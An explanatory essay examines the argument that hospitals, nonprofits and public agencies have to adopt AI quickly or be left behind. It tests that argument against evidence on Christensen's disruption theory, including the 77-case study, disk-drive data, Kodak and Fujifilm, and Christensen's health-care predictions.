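# Disruption rhetoric and premature adoption of AI in hospitals, nonprofits and public agencies

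## What is the fear-of-obsolescence argument for adopting AI?

The fear-of-obsolescence argument is that organizations slow to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) will lose their place to faster ones, so they should start using it now and work out how to supervise it later. Business leaders have heard versions of this argument about one technology after another. Leaders of hospitals, nonprofits and public agencies now hear it about AI at conferences, in the business press and sometimes from their own colleagues.

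In this debate, "AI" covers several kinds of software. Bridgespan (2026), a consultancy that advises nonprofits, uses the term for generative tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, traditional machine-learning applications, and agents, which act on a user's behalf. Many of the machine-learning models that matter to hospitals and agencies are predictive. They produce a risk score or a classification, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, and a staff member decides what to do with it.

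The stakes also differ from those in an ordinary business decision, where a retailer that buys a bad AI tool loses money. A safety-critical organization is one whose errors can kill or injure people, or deprive them of liberty or essential support. Hospitals, prisons, benefits offices and many charities fit this definition. If a benefits office buys a bad AI tool, a family may be unable to pay its rent.

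### The four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will soon change how the work is done.
2. Organizations that adopt late will lose out to those that adopted early, or will fail the people they serve.
3. Lateness does more harm than adopting before checks exist.
4. So an organization should adopt now and build its oversight later.

People rarely state the argument in full. They tend to assert the first two points and appeal to urgency instead of arguing for the rest, though the US Defense Department openly compares the harms in its 2026 AI strategy.

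The argument depends mostly on the claim that waiting does more harm than adopting too early. A hospital director can accept that AI will change medicine, and even that slow hospitals will suffer for it, and still refuse to switch on an untested tool if testing takes three months and a three-month delay does little harm. The conclusion follows only if delay does serious harm and early errors are minor, or at least reversible. Testing also has to take real time, because an organization that could test a tool and adopt it in the same month would not have to choose between testing and adopting quickly.

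The second step combines two different harms, losing out to a rival and failing the people one serves. The first is a worry from the business world, and people who raise it usually cite Clayton Christensen's theory of how well-run firms lose their markets to entrants whose products start out cheaper or worse. The second can happen without a rival. If a tool catches cancers that doctors miss, a hospital without it misses those cancers even if it is the only hospital for a hundred miles. For a public agency or a charity, the second harm is a much more serious reason to hurry than the first.

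### What AI can do in late 2026

The first step of the argument is sound. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study from earlier that year in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, recommending diagnostic tests and managing clinical cases. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and the models on sale in late 2026 are much stronger. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's 2026 survey put physician adoption of AI at 81%.

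AI will change the work, and in many places it already has. A hospital can still ask, without doubting the technology, how a particular product will perform on its own patients, with its own records and tired night staff, because a high score on test cases does not establish that.

### A saying about doctors

Doctors most often hear the argument as the claim that AI will not replace doctors, but doctors who use AI will replace those who do not. The claim started outside medicine, before the current AI boom. Ray Clifford of the Defense Language Institute, the US military's language school, said that computers would not replace teachers, but "teachers who use computers will replace teachers who don't". The chapter *Introduction: Language learning and technology* takes the remark from a 2008 work by Healey and colleagues, so it dates from 2008 or earlier.

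Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, seems to have been the first to make this argument about radiologists. Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* describes his talk on November 27, 2017, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Langlotz was responding to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, already over the edge of the cliff but yet to look down, and had predicted that deep learning would outperform them within five years. To reassure his audience, Langlotz compared the radiologist of the future to an airline pilot with a good autopilot. He concluded that AI would not replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't."

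Others have repeated Langlotz's line or made similar claims. S. Liu of the Chinese Society of Radiology quoted it at an international radiology forum in 2021, credited Langlotz and added that it was becoming reality in China, as the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021* records. In November 2026 Theo Zanos, who heads the health AI division at Northwell Health, repeated it about doctors in general at a Newsweek conference. *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026) reports a milder form from John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, who said that AI will not substitute for doctors, but that they will have to accept using it. Langlotz offered the line as comfort, but in its harsher form it has become a threat. *Doctors warned to embrace AI or risk losing jobs to tech* (Naki, 2026) covers a South African panel on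 AI in medical practice, including a warning that doctors who do not embrace digital methods risk falling behind and perhaps losing their jobs.

The editorial *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019) concludes that AI will not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. Nearly all of its reasons support the first claim. For example, the United States had 60,000 cash machines and 485,000 bank tellers in 1985, and 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. These figures are a fair reply to anyone who expects machines to wipe out a profession, but they do not compare tellers who accepted the machines with tellers who resisted them.

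Langlotz offers less evidence for the second half of the claim, that users will displace non-users. He cites studies in which people working with diagnostic software did better than either the people or the software alone. This would give AI users an edge, but it doesn't show that they would take their colleagues' jobs. He also describes an earlier generation of AI for reading mammograms that radiologists bought in large numbers and that had no appreciable effect on their accuracy. Radiologists who didn't use it missed out on the extra payment that came with it. Langlotz discloses stock options from four companies and AI research contracts from GE, Philips and Siemens, which doesn't make him wrong but does give him a stake in the question.

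Evidence from 2026 weakens the threat further. In the same remarks, Zanos said that radiologists are scarcer than ever, ten years after Hinton's prediction, and a hospital that cannot fill its radiology posts is unlikely to dismiss someone for reading scans without AI. If four in five physicians already use AI, the warning now applies to a minority. Langlotz's warning is also about individuals. A hospital that applies it to itself has to assume that institutions replace one another the way job candidates do, which Langlotz never argued.

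### "Playing it safe"

Fast Company's *Playing it safe is risky business in the age of AI* urges "impact organizations", such as nonprofits and government agencies, to adopt AI boldly. It observes that they usually lag in adopting technology, calls the present "a priceless window of opportunity" for them, and criticizes them for still preferring incremental changes to "decisive, daring action". It argues that AI can free staff from rote administration for the work the organization exists to do. It also says that the "moment to act is now", because the gap between organizations that learn to use AI well and those that do not "will widen exponentially" over the coming years.

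This is almost exactly the second step of the argument, and it is a forecast that could be tested against data on late adopters. The writer adds sensible caveats that AI is no panacea, that it raises serious ethical questions, and that even cheap tools need thoughtful investment, but presents adoption as urgent and the safeguards only as qualifications. The writer also treats the fact that AI tools are cheaper and easier to get than ever as a reason to start at once. It could equally be a reason to wait, because if prices keep falling, a small charity that holds off for a year gets a better tool for less.

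In *Nonprofits are solving 21st century problems—they need 21st century tech*, published in Fortune, Johnson and Farley (2025) wrote that AI is speeding up progress in almost every sector but "exposing a gap" in the social one. Chklovski's editorial *The Innovator's AI Dilemma*, subtitled "Why Playing It Safe Is the Riskiest Strategy", adapts the title of Christensen's best-known book. This is a small example of disruption rhetoric, in which people borrow the word "disruption" and the alarm of Christensen's theory to urge quick adoption, usually without checking whether the theory's conditions hold.

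Chris Brewer, in TechRadar's *Nonprofits should focus on incremental gains for AI success*, agrees that nonprofits should embrace AI at once but recommends the incremental approach that the Fast Company writer criticizes. The difference matters because an organization that adds one modest tool at a time has a chance to find out what went wrong before it adds the next.

### The warning against adopting too soon

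Some advisers to the same organizations worry more about adopting AI too early than about falling behind. In January 2026 the University of Michigan's program in science, technology and public policy published *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a brief by Rebecca Coyne, a master's student there. Coyne (2026) cautions public service organizations against spending time and money on AI "too soon". She writes that what feels like getting ahead of the curve may be a premature reaction to hype and "fear of missing out", and may leave an organization with expensive tools that underperform or do not fit its purpose.

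As evidence, Coyne cites the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when investors and the public expected growth to go on forever. She also lists fields in which predictive tools have produced discriminatory or mistaken results: hiring, lending, criminal justice, child welfare, health insurance coverage and academic integrity. She attributes the mistakes to models treating every pattern in their data alike, whatever caused it. Race or disability often correlates with bad outcomes because of how society has treated people, and a model that learns the correlation will give individuals lower scores because of their race or disability. She stresses that this makes the tools wrong as well as unfair, and that their opacity makes the errors harder to spot.

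Her remedy is six groups of questions to ask before buying. Has anyone other than the vendor evaluated the tool? Can the organization run its own tests before it commits? Does the training data represent the people it serves? How much extra labor will rigorous human oversight take? Would a simpler process, or automation without AI, do the job?

The brief is weakest on the technology itself. Coyne's view that AI is near a peak of hype, where the gap between promise and ability is widest, is hard to defend as a general claim given the clinical results above. Her internet comparison also weakens her case, because although the crash ruined many who had spent too early, the internet went on to change most of what its enthusiasts said it would. Her questions still apply, because a very capable model can fail on a particular agency's data. However, she asks only how the organization might suffer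 if a tool fails, not how its clients might, or what those clients lose while it deliberates.

Jeannie Annan (2026), in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, wants aid groups to be among AI's strongest advocates, but only with evidence, oversight and strict safeguards. She can accept that AI will change the work, and that the people aid groups serve stand to gain from it, without concluding that oversight can come later. Bridgespan's advisers acknowledge that AI can feel to a nonprofit's leaders like "something happening to them" when staff are experimenting, funders are asking questions and peer organizations are running trials, but they reply that AI's role in the sector is not predetermined.

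### Oversight capacity and premature adoption

"Building oversight later" means adopting AI before having oversight capacity, which is the staff, data, authority and procedures that an organization needs to test an AI system before use, monitor it in use and stop it. University of York guidance on generative AI describes much the same cycle of setting up processes that can find errors, monitoring how common they are and what types occur, and then deciding whether the use is safe to continue. An organization can have only part of this capacity. For example, a hospital might employ analysts who notice that a model is failing but have no power to turn it off.

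Spending on tools does not automatically build this capacity. In *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold*, Dyrda (2026) found chief medical, nursing and medical information officers at major health systems who think AI investment is outpacing strategic discipline and that the gap is growing.

Another difficulty with postponing oversight is that the people who would do it may lose skills in the meantime. Tanner reports two views of this risk. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised the prospect of "deskilling" at the Newsweek conference. He said clinicians already grow uncomfortable when the AI is not there, and hospitals need to decide which skills to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, was less worried. He had once feared that young surgeons trained on laparoscopic and robotic methods would not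 know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but he said that fifteen or twenty years later the technology could handle many of those complications without open surgery. His story supports adopting first and solving problems as they come, but it is one surgeon's recollection and doesn't address what happened to patients in the years between.

Premature adoption means putting an AI system into consequential use before there is enough oversight capacity for its risks. Riskier tools need more oversight, so a tool that helps diagnose cancer needs far more than one that drafts newsletters. Adoption can be premature even if, by luck, it turns out well.

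The mammography software that Langlotz describes, known as computer-aided detection, is a clear case of premature adoption. It marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check, and its use was consequential because doctors relied on it in cancer screening. Many radiologists bought it after legislation provided extra payment for it, but the study that Langlotz cites as persuasive evidence on its effect appeared only in 2015, years after the software had spread. Until then, practices used it without good evidence that it made their readings more accurate. Langlotz suggests that its many false alarms may have taught radiologists to ignore it.

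*Before your nonprofit automates* (Hayes, 2026), written by a board member of a small rural nonprofit, describes a borderline case. AI features now appear inside software that nonprofits already use for fundraising, communication and data management, so staff may end up using AI that nobody chose to bring in. Whether this is premature adoption depends on the feature. If it suggests wording for a thank-you letter, little is at stake. If the same update starts ranking families who have applied for emergency help, and staff follow the ranking, the organization has adopted AI prematurely, although nobody there decided to. Hayes, who raised the subject at a board meeting and met little enthusiasm, thinks that not having the conversation is often the riskiest choice. Like the Fast Company writer, Hayes argues from the danger of inaction, but calls for a discussion.

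### Three questions for each case

Cases of AI adoption are easy to misread because people tend to infer a bad motive from a bad outcome and good preparation from a good one. Three separate questions help avoid this mistake: what reason did the organization give for adopting AI, what checks existed on the day of launch, and what happened afterward?

The mammography software was adopted prematurely, but the fear-of-obsolescence argument was not the cause. The reasons were concern about the uneven quality of mammogram reading and the new payments; Langlotz does not mention any fear of being left behind. The checks at launch did not include good evidence that the software improved radiologists' accuracy, and it made no appreciable difference. A case counts against the fear-of-obsolescence argument only if fear of being left behind was a reason for the adoption and the checks were missing.

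## Does disruption theory fit its own cases?

Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, set out disruption theory, which explains how well-run firms lose their markets, in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He extended it with Michael Raynor in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). In his account, these firms still have the skills they need, but they lose because they listen to their best customers and invest where the profits are, as good managers should. This differs from the "creative destruction" that the economist Joseph Schumpeter described decades earlier, in which new technology drives out firms whose skills no longer matter.

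### How a good company loses its market

Christensen built the theory on the makers of hard disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s, when drives were shrinking. The early 14-inch drives went mostly into mainframes. Eight-inch drives followed for minicomputers, 5.25-inch drives for desktop machines, and 3.5-inch drives for later desktops and portables. Each new size opened a new market, and the makers of the old size had to decide whether to make the new one too.

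An established maker spends most of its effort on what Christensen calls sustaining innovation, improving the existing product in ways its current customers value. For a company selling 14-inch drives to mainframe builders, that meant storing more data. Over time the product improves beyond what most customers can use, and many end up paying for performance they do not use. This is called overshoot. Christensen and Raynor illustrate it with word processing. In 1983 typists often had to pause while an Intel 286 chip caught up with them, but twenty years later ordinary processors were faster than mainstream users needed.

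Overshoot lets a newcomer enter with a product that is worse by the established standard but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. The newcomer can start at the low end of the market, with customers who would accept a worse product at a lower price, or in a new market, with people who had no use for the old product. For example, a small disk drive that held too little for a mainframe could still suit a minicomputer.

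The incumbent usually has good reasons for neglecting the newcomer's product. Its best customers do not want it, the margins are thin and the market is small, so a manager who asks for engineers to pursue it will lose the argument to a colleague who wants them for a better version of what the company already sells. The newcomer's product keeps improving until it is good enough for the incumbent's customers, and by then the newcomer has years of experience making it. Something like this happened to Seagate, a leading maker of disk drives, which underrated the 3.5-inch drive and lost its lead for a time.

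All of these steps matter to the definition. If the incumbent never had the skills to respond, its fall is an example of Schumpeter's process, and if a rival beats it with a better product aimed at its best customers, that is ordinary competition. Christensen complained that people ignored the distinction. Hutt (2016) reports that in a 2015 Harvard Business Review article, written with Raynor and Rory McDonald, he called the term "widely misunderstood" and denied that Uber was an example. Uber had competed from early on for people who already took taxis. Fortune (2015) describes the article as separating disruptive innovation from everything else.

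### The 77 cases

When researchers found no statistical support for his theory, Christensen replied that statistical measures were too blunt and that detailed case histories would show the pattern in industry after industry. Andrew King, then at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory with case histories in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015. For each of the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books, they consulted at least one person who knew the industry.

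King and Baatartogtokh asked experts about four elements of the theory. The first two were whether the established firms were improving their product before the newcomer arrived, and whether the improvement exceeded what most customers could absorb. The other two were whether those firms could have made a simpler, cheaper and still profitable product without facing legal or contractual barriers, and whether the leading firms floundered, meaning that they lost significant market share. The interviewers did not mention disruption until the end, so that the theory would not influence the answers. To give the theory the benefit of the doubt, King and Baatartogtokh counted an element as present if two experts on a case disagreed about it.

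| Element | Cases with it | Cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their product | 53 | 24 (31%) |
| Improvement overshot customers' needs | 17 | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents could have responded | 47 | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 29 (38%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) | 70 (91%) |

The 9% refers to seven cases, though some retellings mistakenly give the number as nine. Salesforce.com, Intuit's QuickBooks and Amazon are among the cases that fitted well.

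Accounts also differ on how many experts took part. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, gives 82. Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* gives 79, as do the journal's editors in introducing *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, a set of replies to the study. The figure is almost certainly 79, because King's essay also quotes the study's breakdown of its respondents: 58% academics, 18% authors of book-length histories, 10% financial analysts and 14% participants in the industries. Those shares match whole numbers of people out of 79 (46, 14, 8 and 11), but no whole number out of 82 rounds to 58% (47 is 57% and 48 is 59%).

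Three of the cases show how the theory failed to fit. Christensen and Raynor wrote that the meatpackers Swift and Armour disrupted local slaughterhouses in the 1880s. The experts replied that local butchers had not been improving, since their tools and methods had not changed for decades. The butchers lost out because of the railroads, the economies of a huge "disassembly line" and neighbors' objections to the smell. Christensen and Raynor thought postal services could have offered email themselves, but the services had little control over their labor practices or prices and none of the skills needed to beat AOL. In business lending, credit scoring helped the incumbents instead of displacing them.

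Of the theory's elements, overshoot fit the cases worst, which is a problem because overshoot is supposed to be what lets the newcomer in. Studios gave up hand-drawn animation because it cost too much, and nobody thought it had become too good. When the interviewers asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before endoscopy arrived, a physician who studies health care as an industry wondered what that could mean: "too little risk of death?"

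King and Baatartogtokh suggest other causes for many of the incumbents' troubles. American steel companies, protected from foreign competition, had signed labor contracts with pension and health costs that they could not afford once the protection ended. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions favored very large producers, whether old or new. In at least 30%, newcomers outnumbered incumbents. Thousands of companies rushed onto the early internet and most of them failed, but there were so many that most of the winners were bound to be newcomers, even if every incumbent had been alert. The number of newcomers among the winners is therefore poor evidence that the incumbents were slow.

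### Was the test fair?

Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto thought the study needed to be "more circumspect". In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, published on Digitopoly, he argues that the 24 cases without an improving incumbent should have been excluded, because Christensen's theory applies only to well-run firms. He would also ignore overshoot, since a company can serve its current customers perfectly and still get into trouble. And he finds market-share loss too weak a test, because he takes disruption to mean "a devastating blow from which a firm does not recover".

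He proposes taking the 53 cases with improving incumbents and counting how many of those incumbents failed. The four totals allow anywhere from 24 to 48 of the 53 to have floundered, or 45% to 91%, so they can't show whether such incumbents fail about half the time or about nine times in ten. Using Gans's stricter definition of failure could only lower the figure. Dropping overshoot would also deprive managers of the one advance sign that is supposed to show when a cheap, inferior product has become dangerous, leaving them with only the warning that good companies sometimes miss things.

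Baatartogtokh replied in the comments under Gans's post that Christensen and Raynor discuss overshoot at length and use it to explain why incumbents leave some customers to newcomers. He conceded that "floundering" had been a tough call, but said that a diversified company can suffer a serious blow in one market and survive in its others. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases themselves, so the theory should have fit them unusually well.

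Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School was harsher in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. He counted more than 40 articles that had already tested or challenged the theory, and he objected that the theory has more than four elements. But a case had to show every element to count as a full match, so adding a fifth could have lowered the number of full matches from seven but not raised it.

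His complaint that 79 experts are few for 77 industries is stronger, since most cases must have rested on one person's judgment. King and Baatartogtokh reply that several random errors would not change their main findings. That is true, but a bias shared by the experts is harder to rule out. People who have spent years studying the history of one industry may be inclined to see it as a special case, which would push many of the answers the same way. The bias would have to be very strong to explain away 60 of the 77 cases.

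Christensen himself, writing with McDonald and colleagues in *Disruptive Innovation* (2018), complained that empirical research had rarely engaged with the theory's key propositions. They meant this as a criticism of other researchers, but it also means that business leaders spent two decades acting on propositions that hardly anyone had tested.

### The disk-drive makers

Famous failures can show that success sometimes leads companies to neglect new products, but not how often. *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (King and Tucci, 2002) therefore uses data on 174 organizations, almost every one that made a hard disk drive between 1976 and 1995. If success leads to neglect, the companies that had sold the most drives of the old sizes should have been the least likely to start making the next size.

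They modeled each company's chance of entering the new market in the following year as P = e^Z / (1 + e^Z), where Z is a weighted sum of the company's characteristics, including its past production and sales, its market share and its parent company's revenue. A negative weight on past production and sales would have supported Christensen, but the weight was about 0.62. A company whose past production and sales were one standard deviation above average had roughly 1.9 times the average company's odds of entering.

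King and Tucci then tested whether entering a new market increased a company's sales, using a statistical method that estimates what the company would have sold had it made the opposite choice. Companies that entered the 5.25-inch market could expect later sales of about 87,000 units, compared with about 6,000 had they stayed out. Eight of the ten largest producers in 1995 were established firms that had made an earlier size of drive, and five of those had started with 14-inch drives.

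One of King and Tucci's results appears to favor people who warn against delay. They estimate that the companies that stayed out of the 5.25-inch market would have sold about 18,000 units if they had entered, against 3,000 without entering. But they caution that the estimate leaves out the cost of entering and ignores how every firm's sales would have changed if all the hesitant firms had entered. They also say that their data cannot explain what happened to the very largest firms, where Christensen and Joseph Bower had found that inertia delayed new drives. Their own check on the top five firms found no significant lag, but that is a small sample.

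Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), which compared established drive makers with newcomers between 1981 and 1998, gives Christensen better support. It separated three influences on innovation: cannibalization, an established company's incentive to move first and keep rivals out, and cost differences between that company and its rivals. Cannibalization occurs when a company's new size of drive takes sales from the size it already sells, a loss newcomers don't face. The established makers had strong reasons to move first and a substantial cost advantage, but they still held back. Cannibalization explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between them and the newcomers.

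The two studies are compatible, because King and Tucci compared established firms with one another and Igami compared them with newcomers. Established firms lagged behind newcomers, but the more experienced among them moved sooner than the rest. Stronger warnings would not speed up a company that is holding back to protect its existing sales, because it already knows about the new product and has weighed the tradeoff.

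### Lepore's history and the replies to it

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, made the best-known attack on disruption theory in The New Yorker in June 2014. She re-examined the industries in Christensen's first book. *A Note about Sources* (Lepore, 2014) lists her sources, which include annual reports, the trade press, company histories and oral histories from the Computer History Museum.

According to Will Oremus's summary in Slate (2014), Lepore found that Seagate, a supposed victim of disruption, was still a leader in disk drives, while many of the firms that had attacked it were gone. U.S. Steel, supposedly undone by small "mini-mills", was still the largest American steel producer, and Lepore blamed its struggles more on labor problems than on the mini-mills. She also thought the theory could not predict anything. A "Disruptive Growth Fund" based on it quickly went bust, and in 2007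 Christensen expected the iPhone to fail. She called the reasoning circular because it holds that a company that does not disrupt will fail, and then takes any failure as evidence that the company did not disrupt. Her essay also argues that the theory does not suit hospitals and schools.

Christensen agreed that people overused the word "disruption" but called the rest of the critique "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. Raynor's reply, Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, is much more useful. He helped develop the theory he is defending, but several of his points hold up.

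Raynor reports that in 1966 U.S. Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor, the leading mini-mill company, had $21 million. By 2012 Nucor had $19.4 billion and U.S. Steel $19.3 billion. Lepore is right that U.S. Steel survived, and Raynor is right that a tiny rival caught up with it from the cheap end of the market. The dispute is about the cause. The pension costs that King and Baatartogtokh describe may explain part of U.S. Steel's weakness but not Nucor's strength. Raynor also says that Christensen neither launched nor managed the failed fund, which opened within weeks of the dot-com crash. Nobody can say whether its managers applied the theory without knowing which stocks it held.

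The iPhone is harder for the theory's defenders to explain. Raynor classes it as a sustaining success because Apple went straight for the best customers of established firms. King reports that Christensen later decided it was disruptive, but to personal computers rather than to other phones. Both classifications can be right, but only if one may choose which industry was disrupted after seeing which one was hurt.

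Raynor accepts that case studies cannot test predictions, so he ran an experiment. Business students and executives predicted which of a set of new Intel businesses would succeed, with and without training in the theory. The training improved their accuracy by up to 50%. This is the best evidence that the theory can help people predict, but it covers only one company's ventures and comes from Raynor, who helped develop the theory. "Up to" also leaves the typical gain unclear. King, apparently referring to the same work, thinks it might show only that firms do better with innovations that suit their existing business. Either way, the subjects were judging which new ventures would survive, not what happens to established organizations that wait.

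Raynor's most important argument is that disruption theory explains how newcomers succeed, even though the subtitle of Christensen's first book promises to explain how "new technologies cause great firms to fail". The theory, he says, does not require incumbents to collapse. Mobile phones grew at the expense of landlines, he notes, yet no major American landline company went bankrupt because of them. This is a good defense against Lepore, who had treated the survival of incumbents as a refutation. But it also weakens the fear-of-obsolescence argument, since a theory of how some newcomers succeed does not predict that an established organization will fail. Gans instead reads it as a theory of firm failure, and on his reading far fewer incumbents may qualify as disrupted than King and Baatartogtokh counted.

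Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, takes a position in between. In Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, he faults Lepore for conflating two versions of the theory with each other and with the loose use of the word by consultants and marketers. He accepts new-market disruption but rejects low-end disruption, at least for consumer goods, because it assumes that buyers are rational and can measure everything that matters to them. He thinks this is roughly true of businesses but not of people choosing a phone.

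### Kodak and Fujifilm

Kodak was not one of the 77 cases, but Christensen often cited it, and people now tell its story as a warning against acting too late. In the popular version, Kodak clung to film, ignored digital cameras and failed.

King's account of Kodak is nearly the reverse. Kodak worked with Christensen on its response to digital imaging, and he praised how the company carried it out. Its managers followed his theory's advice and fought for the new market. For a time Kodak was the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of sales, but it still went into Chapter 11 bankruptcy.

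Fujifilm faced the same collapse in demand for film. It made some digital cameras too, but it put much of its effort into finding other uses for its skill at making very thin, very precise chemical coatings. It sold coatings for flat-panel displays, and it also moved into cosmetics and document processing. By 2017 it was a $21 billion business, and digital cameras made up about 5% of it.

Willy Shih, the Kodak executive who had consulted Christensen, later became a Harvard professor and came to think that Kodak had made three mistakes. First, it had enormous advantages in film production but none in digital sensors or electronics, so it should have put its old skills to new uses, as Fujifilm did. Second, it did not think hard enough about what winning in digital cameras would be worth. A film company sells its customers a new roll every few weeks, while a digital camera needs no film and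 has thin margins. Third, Kodak's existing obligations were too large for it to survive as a small digital business, even if it had won.

Two companies are too few to prove a rule, and King is the theory's most persistent critic. The comparison also does not favor standing still, because Fujifilm changed more than Kodak did. But it does contradict the usual lesson that companies fail because they don't adopt new technology. Kodak adopted the new technology, became a market leader in it and went bankrupt anyway, because its survival depended on what it could do well and whether anyone would pay enough for it.

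### A real process, but an uncommon one

The neglect that Christensen described does happen. Several of King and Baatartogtokh's experts gave examples of it beyond the seven full matches. Swift and Armour, by then the incumbents, dismissed boxed beef because it was frozen and their own frozen beef had failed. According to a historian of the industry, they later realized their mistake. Xerox misjudged how much customers would like a Canon copier that was cheaper and easier to maintain. One business professor told King and Baatartogtokh that when students label everything a disruption, he asks them where the improvement curve is. King and Baatartogtokh want managers to keep the theory as a warning against shortsightedness, and to apply the whole of it only where its conditions hold.

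The theory has a poor record as a guide to which new technology to back. In 1995 Christensen and Bower warned drive makers that they were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive just as they had ignored earlier sizes. Gary Marks, a vice president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print, and they told him he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks was right. By 2015 the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives that Christensen and Bower had expected to lose dominated the industry, and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt radiation imaging. X-ray tomography and then MRI improved so quickly that ultrasound became a specialized tool for uses such as prenatal care. A hospital that rebuilt its imaging department around ultrasound in 2003, for fear of being left behind, would have regretted it.

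Future Screening (2016), summarizing the 2015 article, reports that Christensen and his co-authors told managers not to overreact by dismantling a business that was still profitable. They advised managers to try to understand the newcomer's technology or business model and build a new division around the growth it offers. King and Baatartogtokh add that an incumbent can cooperate with the newcomer, as Disney did with the computer animators at Pixar before eventually buying the company.

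None of this amounts to a general rule to adopt early. When disruption does occur, the new product starts out worse than the old one for the established firm's main customers, so the firm's neglect of it looks sensible at first. Christensen advised such firms to set up a semi-independent unit that could learn the new business on a small scale while the main one carried on. A leader who cites him to justify putting an untested tool straight into the organization's main work is doing the opposite of what he advised.

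## Can a hospital, a nonprofit or a public agency be disrupted?

The companies in Christensen's books could go bankrupt, and they sold goods to customers who could buy from someone else. People who warn a hospital or a benefits office that it will be disrupted too assume it can be replaced in the same way.

A newcomer can displace an established organization only if it offers a substitute, the people who use or pay for the service are free to switch, and the established organization can fail. Failing means losing enough income to close or to need rescue by a stronger organization.

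| Organization | Does it have a rival? | Can people leave? | Can it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | Yes | For planned care, within the limits of their insurance | Yes |
| Only hospital in a rural county | Hardly | Only by driving a long way | Yes, even without a rival |
| Nonprofit | Yes, for donations and grants | Funders can, but clients often can't | Yes |
| Benefits office | No | No | Only if lawmakers abolish or replace it |
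| Army | Yes | No | Yes, by losing a war |

A city hospital is most like the companies in the books because it competes for routine visits and planned operations, although a patient in an ambulance does not compare hospitals.

The people who fund a nonprofit are usually not the people it serves. A shelter can lose its donors to a charity with better publicity while its beds are still full, and a badly run shelter can keep its donors for years. A nonprofit's failure may therefore have little to do with whether a newcomer serves its clients better.

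A benefits office has no competitor, because the law gives it the job. Claimants who hate its software cannot apply elsewhere. Lawmakers can hand the work to a contractor, and either slow service or a scandal over a faulty automated system might persuade them to.

Armies do face rivals, which try to destroy them rather than take their customers. A cheap drone that can destroy an expensive tank even resembles the newcomers in Christensen's theory. The fear-of-obsolescence argument therefore fits the US Defense Department much better than it fits a civilian agency.

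### Christensen's plan for health care

Christensen thought newcomers could and should disrupt hospitals. Christensen, Bohmer and Kenagy (2000), in *Will Disruptive Innovations Cure Health Care?*, argued that American medical schools, specialists and general hospitals had overshot what most patients need. They sorted medical problems by difficulty. For the simplest, such as a strep infection, a test gives a clear diagnosis and a rule determines the treatment. Harder problems require a clinician to recognize a pattern of symptoms, and the hardest require a team to reason through them. As science advances, illnesses move down this scale, so nurses can take over work from family doctors, family doctors from specialists, and clinics from hospitals.

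Their best examples are home glucose meters, which let people with diabetes track their disease without the laboratory test it once required, and angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens a narrowed artery with a balloon and spares the patient bypass surgery. Patients gained from both, while the companies that made large laboratory testers and, to a degree, heart surgeons lost out. General hospitals lost some of the work but kept operating.

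Christensen and his co-authors wrote that existing institutions, too, "will be replaced, soon enough", apart from some general hospitals for the sickest patients. No teaching hospital in Massachusetts had made money the year before they wrote, and they compared such losses to the $20 billion that makers of mainframes and minicomputers lost between 1988 and 1993. But their prediction depends on the claim of overshoot, which is much easier to believe for earaches than for surgery, where the experts King consulted saw none.

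They also held up the retailer Kresge as a model for hospital leaders. When discount stores arrived in the 1960s, Kresge closed a tenth of its old variety stores every year and put the cash into its own discount chain, Kmart. Woolworth tried to fund both kinds of store, and both failed. But Kmart filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, less than two years after the article appeared. Following the advice could also do more harm at a hospital than it did at Kresge, because patients may not find another maternity ward as easily as shoppers can find another variety store.

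In the article, Christensen and his co-authors warned that "disaster will result" if anyone forces clinicians or patients to use cheaper technology. They imagined an insurer making heart specialists use a small portable ultrasound machine in place of a sharper one, so that a specialist might miss something important. The same machine would help a family doctor who otherwise had only a stethoscope. They also suggested that regulators could require radiologists at a second-opinion center to check images from a cheap X-ray machine used in doctors' offices. These passages contradict leaders who use the article to defend adopting now and building oversight later.

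Christensen returned to the subject in *The Innovator's Prescription*, a 2009 book with the physicians Jerome Grossman and Jason Hwang. Christensen and Hwang (2009) told doctors and patients in *The innovator's Rx for health care* that "disruption is coming soon". They pointed to MinuteClinic, a chain of small clinics in CVS pharmacies where nurse practitioners treat simple complaints, and to Google Health and Microsoft HealthVault, which let patients keep their own medical records. Google shut its service in 2012 and Microsoft in 2019.

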